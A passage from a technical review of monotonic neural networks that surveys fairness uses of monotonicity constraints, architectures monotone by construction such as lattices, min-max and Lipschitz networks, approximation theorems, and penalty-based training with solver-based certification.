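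The constraint makes the model fit the data worse in both the asthma case and the temperature case, so designers can't tell from a worse fit whether they have corrected the model or introduced an error. Testing the model on new patients doesn't resolve this if they received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data, because the correct constraint on asthma could then lower test accuracy.

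*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), which compares constrained and unconstrained credit models, recommends using both economic reasoning and evidence from the training data to choose which inputs to constrain. It also imposes some wrong constraints on purpose to measure the harm they do. Reasoning and evidence can both be wrong, as in the pneumonia data, where the evidence favoured the wrong direction for asthma and a plausible general belief favours the wrong one for temperature. Designers also need to know how the data came about and which decision the model will inform.

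### Monotonicity as a fairness rule

Fairness is a different reason to impose a direction, one that may apply whatever the data show. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose constraints to enforce the principles that a model should not penalise good attributes and should favour the less fortunate when people are otherwise equal.

Ordinary training can produce models that violate monotonicity. One neural network was trained to predict from university grades and an admission test whether law students would pass the bar exam. Among students with a test score of 15, it gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, an unconstrained additive model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on a payment than among those two or three months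 behind. Only 122 people in the training data were at least three months behind, so the model was probably fitting noise. Monotonicity constraints removed both reversals.

Wang and Gupta also report that the constraints hardly affected test accuracy in most of their experiments. For the law students, that means little because 94.86% of the students in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would be about as accurate as the constrained model, which was right 94.97% of the time.

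Monotonicity can also keep other fairness measures from lowering the chances of better-qualified candidates. Cole and Williamson simulated an admissions system with a majority and a minority group whose qualifications have different spreads. An unconstrained model gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty for unequal acceptance rates reduced this to 1.13, but candidates with a qualification score between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance than those at 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint removed this drop and gave a ratio of 1.11. The constrained model lowered the threshold for acceptance and made the best candidates less certain of a place.

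One objection is that equal treatment of similar individuals can leave groups with very different average scores. Suppose a charity scores school projects and never gives a poorer school a lower score than a richer one with a project of the same size. Large projects score 0.6 at poorer schools and 0.5 at richer ones, and small projects score 0.2 and 0.1. If 10% of the poorer schools' projects and 90% of the richer schools' projects are large, the poorer schools average 0.24 and the richer ones average 0.46. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

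Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits such a gap. If no type of project is more than $C$ times as common among richer schools as among poorer ones, the richer schools' average can be at most $C$ times the poorer schools'. In the charity example $C$ is 9, so the bound allows a much larger gap than the actual one. In an experiment with real school projects and 28 inputs, monotonicity constraints reduced the largest gap in selection rates favouring less poor schools from an already small 0.75 percentage points to 0.26.

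Equal group averages can hide unfair treatment of individuals. In another example from Wang and Gupta, men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Both sexes have the same acceptance rate, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been the other sex.

People can also disagree about which rule is fair. Cole and Williamson exclude protected attributes, such as race or gender, from the inputs so that nobody can gain by belonging to a different group. Wang and Gupta's second principle uses an attribute such as poverty to favour some applicants over others. If a school's poverty level counted as a protected attribute, a model that gave poorer schools extra points would satisfy Wang and Gupta's rule but break Cole and Williamson's.

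Wang and Gupta acknowledge that their method is fully effective only if designers identify and constrain every relevant input. Unconstrained inputs can act as proxies for constrained ones. For example, a lender's score might never fall as an applicant's income rises, but still be lower for applicants from neighbourhoods where most people are poor. Designers can't apply a monotonicity constraint directly to an address because addresses have no natural order.

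## Networks that are monotone by construction

Hard monotonicity means that increasing an input never moves the output against the direction designers chose, even for combinations of inputs that nobody has tested. The networks in this section are monotone by construction, so no choice of weights can make them violate that direction. The guarantee therefore still holds after retraining, which Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, considers necessary for regulated credit scores. The difficulty is excluding every non-monotone function without also excluding monotone functions that the task needs.

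### Non-negative weights

The oldest method restricts the signs of the weights. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace it to Archer and Wang (1993). Each unit of an ordinary network computes

$$h = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant and σ is the unit's non-linear function, called its activation. If no weight is negative and σ never falls, the whole network is monotone. The proof takes two steps.

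1. When some $x_i$ rise and none fall, no term $w_i x_i$ falls, so neither the sum nor $h$ falls.
2. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, so by the same reasoning the final output doesn't fall either.

Gradient descent could push a weight below zero, so the network usually stores an unrestricted number and uses its absolute value or square as the weight.

Runje and Shankaranarayana also handle decreasing and free inputs. The designer marks each input 1 (increasing), −1 (decreasing) or 0 (free). The first layer then uses $|w|$, $-|w|$ or the unrestricted $w$ for that input's weights, and all later layers use $|w|$. A free input can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, so it can move the output in either direction. In another version, an ordinary network processes the free inputs and passes its results to the constrained layers.

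Which inputs to leave unconstrained also matters outside finance. Hao, Han and Bahmani (2026), in *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework*, use a monotone network to model how two bonded surfaces separate. Damage must increase with the force that drives it. Another input is how much the surfaces slide rather than open. One version of the network leaves this input unconstrained, while another constrains it for materials that become tougher as sliding increases.

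### Why the simplest version fails

Most modern networks use the activation ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With non-negative weights, a ReLU network is convex as well as monotone. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Applying ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, so adding layers can't make the network represent a non-convex function.

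For a credit score, convexity means that each extra €1,000 of income adds at least as many points as the previous €1,000. A lender who thinks extra income matters less as income grows couldn't use such a network.

A convex network cannot closely approximate min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. The function's values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. Suppose a convex network came within $e$ of all three. Its value at 1 would have to be at least $1 - e$. But convexity limits that value to the average of the other two, which is at most $0.5 + e$. So $e$ must be at least 0.25, however many units the network has. For the square root of x between 0 and 1, Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) give the unavoidable error as 1/8 in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*.

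Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same failure with x³ between −1 and 1. The network fails on the left half of this curve, which is concave, and increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit there.

The output is also convex in the free inputs if they enter through the first layer. Their effect can then be U-shaped, like the effect of body temperature on the risk of death, but it can't rise and then fall.

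The older remedy is a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. It is neither convex nor concave (bent the opposite way), but it makes the network hard to train. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs of 0.5, each with a weight of 0.1. The sum is 5, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at its steepest, so gradient descent makes only tiny adjustments. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights would largely cancel, but non-negative weights all push the sum the same way. This is consistent with Sartor and colleagues' finding that these networks depend heavily on their starting weights. They add that a network with bounded activations has a bounded output, so it can't continue a rising trend far beyond the training data.

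### Reflecting the activation

An ordinary ReLU network can compute min(x, 1) exactly:

$$\min(x, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This formula contains two weights of −1, one inside ReLU and one outside. The two sign reversals cancel, so the function is increasing, but a rule applied to each weight separately forbids both.

The solution is to move the two minus signs into the activation. The reflected ReLU is

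$$\text{ReLU}^*(z) = -\text{ReLU}(-z) = \min(z, 0)$$

and min(x, 1) becomes $1 + \text{ReLU}^*(x - 1)$, with no negative weight. The reflected activation is still increasing, but it is concave.

Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units of each layer into three groups, which use the original activation, its reflection, and a bounded activation made by joining pieces of the other two. With ReLU, the bounded activation returns its input between −1 and 1, and stays at −1 below that range and at 1 above it. Designers choose how many units go into each group. If they use only reflected units, the output is concave, which would guarantee the lender that an extra dollar of income never has a larger effect at a higher income.

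The third group seems necessary in a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between the inputs and the output. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and a sum of increasing convex and concave functions can't have this shape. The convex part is steepest at the right end and the concave part at the left end, so the slope of the sum in the middle can't exceed those two slopes added together. If the sum is nearly flat at both ends, both of those slopes are small.

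Two layers remove this limit, as Sartor and colleagues show with the function

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 + \text{ReLU}^*(\alpha x - 0.5)\big)$$

The inner activation stops the function from rising above 1, and the outer one stops it from falling below 0. In between, its slope is α, so a large α makes it almost a step from 0 to 1. The two activations level off on opposite sides, ReLU on the left and its reflection on the right. Sartor and colleagues prove that layers alternating between such activations can approximate any monotone function, so the third group is unnecessary.

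They also show that ordinary ReLU is enough if every weight is zero or negative and the number of layers is even. The first formula for min(x, 1) has this form, with both weights equal to −1. Two negative layers with a ReLU between them compute the same function as two positive layers with a reflected ReLU between them. So with ReLU, a network of non-positive weights can compute functions such as min(x, 1) that a network of non-negative weights can't.

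These networks can still be hard to train. If all constants start at zero and the inputs are positive, the first layer of non-positive weights outputs only zeros. If the inputs are negative, the second layer does. In both cases the gradient vanishes. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the sign of each weight choose the activation:

$$\hat{y} = W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b$$

Here $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere in each. The second term is increasing too, because $\sigma(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises and a negative weight reverses that. With ReLU, a weight of 1 gives $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and a weight of −1 gives its reflection through the origin, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Weights can change sign during training, and the usual starting values work. A simple implementation needs a second matrix multiplication per layer, though Sartor and colleagues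 noticed no slowdown in the networks they tested. They leave open whether the approach extends to activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative numbers.

### Minimum and maximum

Instead of changing the activation, Joseph Sill's min-max network (1998) builds curves out of flat pieces. As Mikulincer and Reichman describe it, the first layer computes linear functions with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. The second layer takes the maximum of each group, and the output is the minimum of those maxima:

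$$f(x) = \min_k\ \max_{j \in G_k}\ (w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $G_k$ is the $k$-th group. Neither a minimum nor a maximum can fall when the numbers it compares rise, so the network is monotone. The maxima alone would be convex, but taking their minimum allows concave shapes. With two groups of one function each, $x$ and the constant 1, the network computes min(x, 1). Sill proved that min-max networks can come as close as desired to any continuous monotone function on a bounded region, and Daniels and Velikova (2010) extended the design to partially monotone functions.

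At almost every input, the output equals just one of the linear functions. Gradient descent adjusts only that function, so some of the others may never be used. Runje and Shankaranarayana call these networks very difficult to train.

A smooth substitute for the maximum spreads the adjustments. A common choice is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_j e^{\beta a_j}$$

which approaches the largest $a_j$ as β grows and still never falls when any $a_j$ rises. If β is 1 and two functions have the values 2 and 1, the result is 2.31. The first function gets 73% of the adjustment and the second gets 27%. According to Tan, a smooth version of the min-max network by Igel (2024) repaired the original's training problem.

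### Tables with ordered entries

A lattice is a table of output values for chosen combinations of inputs, with interpolation in between. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe networks of lattices as the most widely used monotone method in practice. With two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest lattice has four entries, one for each corner of a square:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)\,x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1 x_2\,\theta_{11}$$

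The slope in $x_1$ is

$$(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$$

This can't be negative if $\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \ge \theta_{01}$. So making the function monotone in an input only requires putting neighbouring entries in the right order along that input, and free inputs need no such ordering.

Suppose $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is payment record. An applicant with a low income and a bad record gets 300 points, one with a high income and a bad record gets 400, one with a low income and a clean record gets 500, and one with a high income and a clean record gets 700. Raising income from low to high adds 100 points if the record is bad and 200 if it is clean. The table allows such interactions and still guarantees that a higher income or a better record never lowers the score.

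The size of the table is the main problem. As *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) points out, a lattice over $d$ inputs needs $2^d$ entries. That is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about 268 million for 28, the number of inputs in a loan data set that researchers often use to test monotone networks. Lattices are also rigid, because with only two entries per input, the output is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. A finer table can approximate any continuous monotone function, but with $m$ entries per input it needs $m^d$ in total.

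Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduce both problems. They first pass each input through a calibrator, a curve learned for that input alone, and then combine many lattices instead of using one huge one. In a comparison Runje and Shankaranarayana report for the loan data, the deep lattice network still had 29,949 adjustable numbers, while their own network had 177. These counts partly reflect how large the researchers chose to make each network, so they don't show the smallest size that would work.

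### Integrating a positive function

A function of one input increases wherever its slope is positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore use a neural network to compute the slope instead of the output. The only restriction is that this network's output must be positive. With a constrained input $x$ and free inputs $v$, the function can take the form

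$$f(x, v) = b(v) + \int_0^x g(t, v)\,dt, \qquad g > 0$$

where $b$ and $g$ can be ordinary networks with weights of any sign. To approximate min(x, 1), $g$ would be close to 1 up to x = 1 and close to 0 afterwards. The function is strictly increasing, so each output corresponds to only one value of $x$ for a given $v$. Wehenkel and Louppe need this property because they use their networks to build reversible transformations of probability distributions.

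The computer usually has to estimate the integral from the values of $g$ at several points, so each prediction requires running the network several times. A coarse estimate can also break the guarantee of monotonicity. Suppose $g(t) = e^{-10t}$ and the estimate is $x$ times the value of $g$ halfway between 0 and $x$. The estimate falls from 0.074 at $x = 0.2$ to 0.054 at $x = 0.4$, although the true integral rises from 0.086 to 0.098.

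The formula also guarantees a direction for only one input. Adding a separate integral for each constrained input would make the function additive in those inputs, so it couldn't represent the lattice example, where a clean payment record increases the effect of income.

### Adding a slope to a network that can't fall too fast

If a function never falls by more than λ for each unit that an input rises, adding λ times that input makes it increasing. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, turn this observation into a network:

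$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i$$

where $I$ is the set of constrained inputs and $g$ is a network whose slope in every input stays between −λ and λ. The slope of $f$ in each constrained input is then between 0 and 2λ. The weights of $g$ can have either sign, but training scales them down whenever they are large enough to make $g$ too steep.

For min(x, 1), λ can be 0.5. The network $g$ then has to compute $0.5 - 0.5\,|x - 1|$, a tent-shaped function that rises with slope 0.5 until x = 1 and then falls with slope −0.5. Adding 0.5x gives a slope of 1 before the peak and 0 after it.

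The tent needs an absolute value, but a ReLU network can't compute |x| when its slope is limited to 1, even though |x| is no steeper than that. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative numbers, which leaves some of the allowed slope unused. Kitouni and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers in small groups of units. Given x/2 and −x/2, it returns −|x|/2 and |x|/2, and subtracting the first from the second gives |x|.

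The limit must also apply to each input's slope separately. If it applied to the length of the gradient (the vector of all the slopes), $g$ couldn't have a slope of −λ in two inputs at once, because the gradient's length would then be at least √2λ. As a result, $f$ could never be flat in both inputs at once.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) reports that the method adds hardly any computing time. The method also guarantees robustness, because a small change in an input can have only a limited effect on the output. But the designers have to choose λ. *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2024) objects that if λ is too small, the network can't learn relationships steeper than λ allows. A larger λ lets the network learn steeper relationships but weakens the guarantee of robustness.

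Kitouni and colleagues warn against constraining a network's output to increase with each of two inputs if those inputs always move in opposite directions in the data. Such data contain no example of one input rising while the other stays fixed.

### Keeping long-lived particles at the LHC

Kitouni and colleagues developed this design for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Protons collide there about 40 million times a second and produce far more data than anyone could store. A system called a trigger immediately selects which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest.

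One task of the LHCb trigger is to find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. They typically travel about a centimetre before they decay into other particles. The classifier examines pairs of tracks that seem to start at the same point, where such a particle may have decayed. It has four inputs:

- the combined momentum of the two tracks at right angles to the beam
- a measure of how badly the tracks fit an origin in the proton collision itself
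- the quality of the fit to a shared starting point
- the distance of that point from the collision, relative to the measurement uncertainty.

Physicists especially want to keep particles that live longer than known physics predicts, because these would be the most interesting discoveries. But in the simulated training data, candidates extremely far from the collision usually come from something else, such as particles that hit the detector material and produce new ones. In a simplified version with two inputs, an unconstrained network therefore learned to reject very distant candidates. This suited the training data, where few of the wanted particles live longer than about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but the network would also have rejected particles with unexpectedly long lives.

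Unlike the pneumonia researchers, who found the asthma rule after training, the physicists could anticipate this error. They required that a greater distance or momentum never lower a candidate's score. With this constraint, the network selected a nearly constant share of the wanted particles at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds. Overall, however, it lost a few per cent of the wanted particles, because the trigger can pass on only a fixed amount of data, and accepting more false candidates with extreme values leaves less capacity for candidates with ordinary values.

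A monotone model built from decision trees also kept the long-lived particles, but its boundary between accepted and rejected candidates was jagged, which can complicate later analysis. The network's boundary was smooth. According to Nolte and colleagues, LHCb was using the network to collect data in 2022, at about 40 terabits per second.

### Separate streams for free inputs

Kim and Lee guarantee the direction by controlling which paths the constrained inputs can take through the network. Each hidden layer has three parts. The exponentiated part $e$ carries the constrained inputs, the ReLU part $r$ carries the free inputs, and the confluence part $c$ passes information from the free inputs to the constrained stream. From the second layer on, they compute

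$$e_i = \text{clip}\big(\exp(W)\,[e_{i-1},\, c_{i-1}] + b\big), \qquad c_i = \text{clip}(W r_{i-1} + b), \qquad r_i = \text{ReLU}(W r_{i-1} + b)$$

where each formula has its own weights $W$ and constants $b$. The clip function replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above a fixed $n$ with $n$. In the first layer, $e$ receives only the constrained inputs, while $c$ and $r$ receive only the free ones.

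The constrained inputs reach the output only through the weights $\exp(W)$, which are always positive, so increasing one of these inputs can't lower the output. The free inputs can pass through weights of either sign before they join the constrained stream. The clip function prevents the convexity problem because it is convex around 0 and concave around $n$.

The free inputs can change how much a constrained input matters. Suppose $n$ is 3 and a unit in $e$ adds an income signal between 0 and 3 to a signal from the confluence part. If the confluence signal is 0, income can raise the unit's output by 3. If it is 2, income can raise the output by only 1, because the output is capped at $n$. This interaction requires at least two hidden layers. With one, the free and constrained inputs are combined only in the final sum, so neither can change the other's effect.

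The exponential function makes the weights positive whatever the value of $W$, so gradient descent can adjust $W$ freely. Kim and Lee prefer this to taking absolute values, which they think may keep training from reaching the best weights. However, an exponential is never zero, so training can make the weight of an irrelevant constrained input very small but can't remove it.

### How many layers are enough

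Universal approximation means that a family of networks can approximate any function of a given kind as closely as desired. An unrestricted network needs only one hidden layer to do this for continuous functions on a bounded region. Depth matters much more when the weights must be non-negative.

Daniels and Velikova proved that networks with non-negative weights and sigmoid activations can approximate any continuous monotone function of $k$ inputs on a closed, bounded region, using at most $k$ hidden layers. For one input, the network's output is shaped like a staircase. Each hidden unit switches on at a certain input value and adds a step whose height is a non-negative weight. The proof then adds one input and one layer at a time. Runje and Shankaranarayana use this theorem to derive a bound on the number of layers that also grows with the number of inputs, although their best networks had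 far fewer layers than the bound.

Mikulincer and Reichman prove that three hidden layers and an output layer suffice for any number of inputs, if the weights are non-negative and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its weighted sum reaches a threshold. Sartor and colleagues extend the result to any increasing activations that level off on alternating sides from one layer to the next. They prove that a network with three such hidden layers can match any monotone function exactly at any finite set of points.

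Building such a network starts with sorting the points by their output values. The first two hidden layers separate each point from those with higher values. Each unit in the third layer corresponds to one point and switches on for exactly those points whose values are at least as high as that point's. The output layer adds up the nonnegative differences between successive values.

A monotone network that matches a monotone function $f$ at all corners of a fine grid also approximates $f$ between them. Any input $x$ lies in a cell with lowest corner $a$ and highest corner $b$. By monotonicity, both $f(x)$ and the network's output lie between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$, so the error can't exceed $f(b) - f(a)$.

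A single hidden layer of threshold units cannot represent every monotone function, even with only two inputs. Suppose a function must be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). These values are consistent with monotonicity, since none of the last three points is at least as high as (1, 1) in both inputs. A unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that switches on at (1, 1) has $w_1 + w_2$ at or above its threshold. Then $2w_1$ or $2w_2$ must also reach the threshold, so the unit switches on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). Any unit that raises the output at (1, 1) above its value at (0, 0) therefore also raises it at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where it should stay 0.

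Mikulincer and Reichman's example omits the point (0, 0), so their argument works only if the output layer has no constant. With a constant of −1, two units would fit the other three points, one testing whether the first input reaches 1 and the other testing whether the second does.

A second hidden layer solves the problem with all four points. The first layer tests whether each input reaches 1, and a unit in the second layer switches on only if both inputs do. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether two hidden layers are always enough for approximation.

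These theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. For the networks of Kitouni and colleagues, what has been proved depends on the method used to limit the slope during training. With one method, the network provably can approximate every monotone function within the slope limit. Nolte and colleagues prefer another method because it trains better. They say there is no such proof for it yet, but they haven't found a function it couldn't fit. Kim and Lee cite Mikulincer and Reichman's theorem in support of networks with some free inputs, but the theorem covers only functions that are monotone in every input.

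### How many units monotonicity can cost

A network with few layers may still need many units. For $n$ data points with $d$ inputs, Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses $dn + 2n$ units, or 12,000 for 1,000 applicants described by 10 inputs. They also prove that for some data sets the first layer needs at least $n$ units. Unrestricted threshold networks can use far fewer. With one hidden layer, the number grows in proportion to $n/d$ for typical arrangements of points, and deeper networks need only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ units.

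For a function on inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most $L$, their bound on the number of units needed for an error of at most ε is

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

With $L = 1$ and $ε = 0.1$, the bound is 800 units for two inputs and about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ for ten. This is the worst case, and many functions need far fewer units.

The strongest result is from Mikulincer and Reichman, who prove that there is a monotone function of $d$ inputs that an unrestricted threshold network can compute with polynomially many units in $d$. A threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least $e^{d^{\alpha}}$ units, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, even to get within 1/2 of the same function everywhere. The proof builds on the result that banning the "not" operation can make a logic circuit for a monotone function exponentially larger. Negative weights play a similar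 part in networks by allowing intermediate results that fall as the inputs rise, which can be useful even when the final output only rises.

The function comes from graph theory, and nothing suggests that credit scores or medical risks resemble it. The theorem also applies only to threshold networks whose weights are all non-negative, so it doesn't cover networks such as those of Kitouni and colleagues, in which $g$ can have weights of both signs.

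The table summarises the main routes. Each guarantees the chosen direction, though the integral does so only if the computer estimates it suitably.

| Route | What else the theory guarantees | Cost in size or training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | The function is convex, so many monotone functions are out of reach | Little beyond an ordinary network |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Approximates any continuous monotone function | Small gradients; sensitive to starting weights; output levels off far from the data |
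| ReLU, reflected and bounded units | Approximates any continuous monotone function | Designers must divide the units into groups |
| Activation chosen by the sign of the weight | Approximates any continuous monotone function with three hidden layers | A second matrix multiplication per layer |
| Min-max network | Approximates any continuous monotone function | Only one linear function learns from each example, unless a smooth version replaces the minimum and maximum |
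| Single lattice | Approximates any continuous monotone function if the table is fine enough | At least $2^d$ entries for $d$ inputs |
| Integral of a positive network | Strictly increasing in one input | Several runs of the network per prediction; interactions between constrained inputs are difficult |
| Bounded slope plus a linear term | Limited sensitivity to small changes; approximates any monotone function within the slope limit, for one method of scaling the weights | Designers must choose λ; needs a special activation |
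| Three streams | Approximation theorem covers only the case with no free inputs | Needs at least two hidden layers for free and constrained inputs to interact |

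## Training towards monotonicity and proving it afterwards

Soft monotonicity keeps the structure of an ordinary network and only encourages the right direction during training. The first premise of the argument for monotonic networks is that this direction holds for every input, which such training doesn't guarantee. Researchers have tried to fix this by proving that the trained network is monotone, and by correcting its output whenever it isn't.

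### Hints and penalties

Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, generate artificial pairs of inputs. They draw an input $x$ from a distribution fitted to the training data, then make a copy $x'$ in which one value has moved by a random amount in the direction that should raise the output $y$. The error for the pair is

$$E = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y(x') \ge y(x)\\ \big(y(x)-y(x')\big)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

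Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average error over all pairs. If the network gives $x$ a probability of 0.7 and $x'$ only 0.6, the pair's error is 0.01.

One test used 666 credit card applications with six inputs, a network with six hidden units, 500 pairs per input and a λ of 5,000. The meaning of the inputs was confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa inferred the direction of each input's effect from the sign of its weight in a linear model. On new pairs, the average squared monotonicity error was 0.005115 without hints and 0.000020 with them, which corresponds to typical falls in probability of about 0.07 and 0.004. The hints removed most of the violation but not all, and Sill later described the method as enforcing monotonicity only approximately.

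A more recent form of penalty uses the slope at single points instead of pairs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, add λR(f) to the loss, where

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i \in I} \max\Big(0,\ -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the set of constrained inputs and the average runs over points $x$ spread evenly across the permitted range. A slope of −2 at a point adds 4, and a positive slope adds nothing. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so each training step estimates it from 1,024 new random points.

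### Between the sampled points

Suppose a lender's network computes a score from income alone:

$$f(x) = x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1.4) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1.6)$$

where $x$ is income in tens of thousands of euros, from 0 to 3, and the score is in hundreds of points. If the lender checks incomes of €0, €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000, the scores are 0, 100, 140 and 240. They rise each time, and the slope at each of these incomes is 1, so both penalties are zero. But between €14,000 and €16,000 the slope is −2, and the score falls from 140 to 100.

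Random sampling would soon find this dip, because the dip covers a fifteenth of the range. Dips can be much harder to find when there are more inputs. A dip that covers a tenth of the range of each of ten inputs takes up one ten-billionth of the input space. Ten thousand training steps with 1,024 points each would have about a 0.1% chance of sampling it. Liu and colleagues expect their samples to cover the input space well over the course of training, but acknowledge that sampling could fail when there are many inputs. For data with 276 inputs, they therefore compress the unconstrained inputs into ten numbers first.

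Many penalties are computed only on the training data. Sartor and colleagues point out that these enforce monotonicity only for inputs like those in the data, so the model may not be monotonic for unusual applicants.

Plots also cannot prove that a model is monotonic. Liu and colleagues used a monotonicity penalty to train a network to predict rearrest from the COMPAS data, where the risk should rise with four counts of past offences. They plotted the predicted risk for one defendant as each count varied with the others held fixed, and the curves looked monotonic. But lowering several counts together raised the predicted risk, at a combination of values the plots did not cover.

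### Finding the smallest slope

To prove that a ReLU network is monotone, Liu and colleagues compute its smallest slope in any constrained input and check that it isn't negative. With one hidden layer, the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and its slope in input $\ell$ is $\sum_i a_i w_{i\ell} z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. The slope therefore depends on $x$ only through the pattern of active units. The task is to find

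$$U = \min_{x,\ \ell \in I}\ \sum_i a_i w_{i\ell} z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad l_i(1-z_i) \le w_i \cdot x + b_i \le u_i z_i,\quad z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ can take. The two inequalities make each $z_i$ agree with $x$. In the income example, the unit that switches on at 1.4 has a lowest value of −1.4 and a highest value of 1.6. At $x = 1.5$ its value is 0.1, and the right-hand inequality, 0.1 ≤ 1.6z, rules out $z = 0$.

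This is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers split it into cases and discard those that can't contain the minimum. For the income example, the solver returns the minimum slope, −2, and an income at which it occurs.

Solvers can also stop before finding the exact minimum and return a lower bound on $U$. If this bound is at least zero, the network is monotone. One simple way to get a bound is to let each $z_i$ be any number between 0 and 1, which gives about −2.53 in the example. A negative bound like this one is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be positive.

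The full procedure combines the penalty with the proof:

1. Train the network with λ set to 1.
2. Compute $U$ or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is at least zero, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by 10 and train again.

At first the loop kept producing networks whose smallest slope was just below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small positive constant $b$ to the penalty. Their printed formula, with $\max(b, -\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, would stop penalising slopes between $-b$ and 0, which are the slopes the constant was meant to remove. They presumably meant to penalise every slope below $b$.

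In their tests, $U$ generally rose with λ, but that doesn't prove the loop always ends with a useful network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a constant function obeys every monotonicity rule. A strong enough penalty could therefore produce a network that passes the proof because its output doesn't depend on the constrained inputs.

### Proofs for deeper networks

For a network with 100 hidden units in one layer, the proof took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. In deeper networks, the slope contains products of the on-off variables from different layers. Making the problem linear again requires a new variable for every path through the network. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues write that current solvers can't solve the problem for even this small network within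 a time limit such as one hour.

Liu and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into pairs of layers and prove that each pair is monotone, which guarantees that the whole network is too. A monotone network can still fail this test. If one pair computes −x and the next reverses the sign again, the network is increasing but neither pair is. To avoid such cases, they apply the penalty to every pair during training.

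The networks that they chose for their comparisons were small:

| Data | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Hidden layers | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 4 | 3 | 23,112 |
| Comments on blog posts | 276 | 8 | 1 | 8,492 |
| Loan defaults | 28 | 5 | 3 | 8,502 |
| Chest X-rays | 4 and an image | 2 | 3 | 12,792 |

The X-ray figure leaves out the much larger pretrained network that processes the image. The proof doesn't need to cover that network, because the constrained inputs, age and the number of follow-up examinations, don't pass through it.

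The solver can prove that a network is monotonic even when a check of the weights' signs cannot. In one of four networks that Liu and colleagues examined, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. The solver proved that other paths always outweighed them.

### Training on counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, a tool that looks directly for violations of monotonicity. It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a set of logical and linear conditions. COMET writes each ReLU unit as a pair of these conditions, then searches for two inputs that differ only in a constrained value, where the input with the higher value gets the lower output. If the solver reports that no such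 pair exists, the network is monotone over the range searched.

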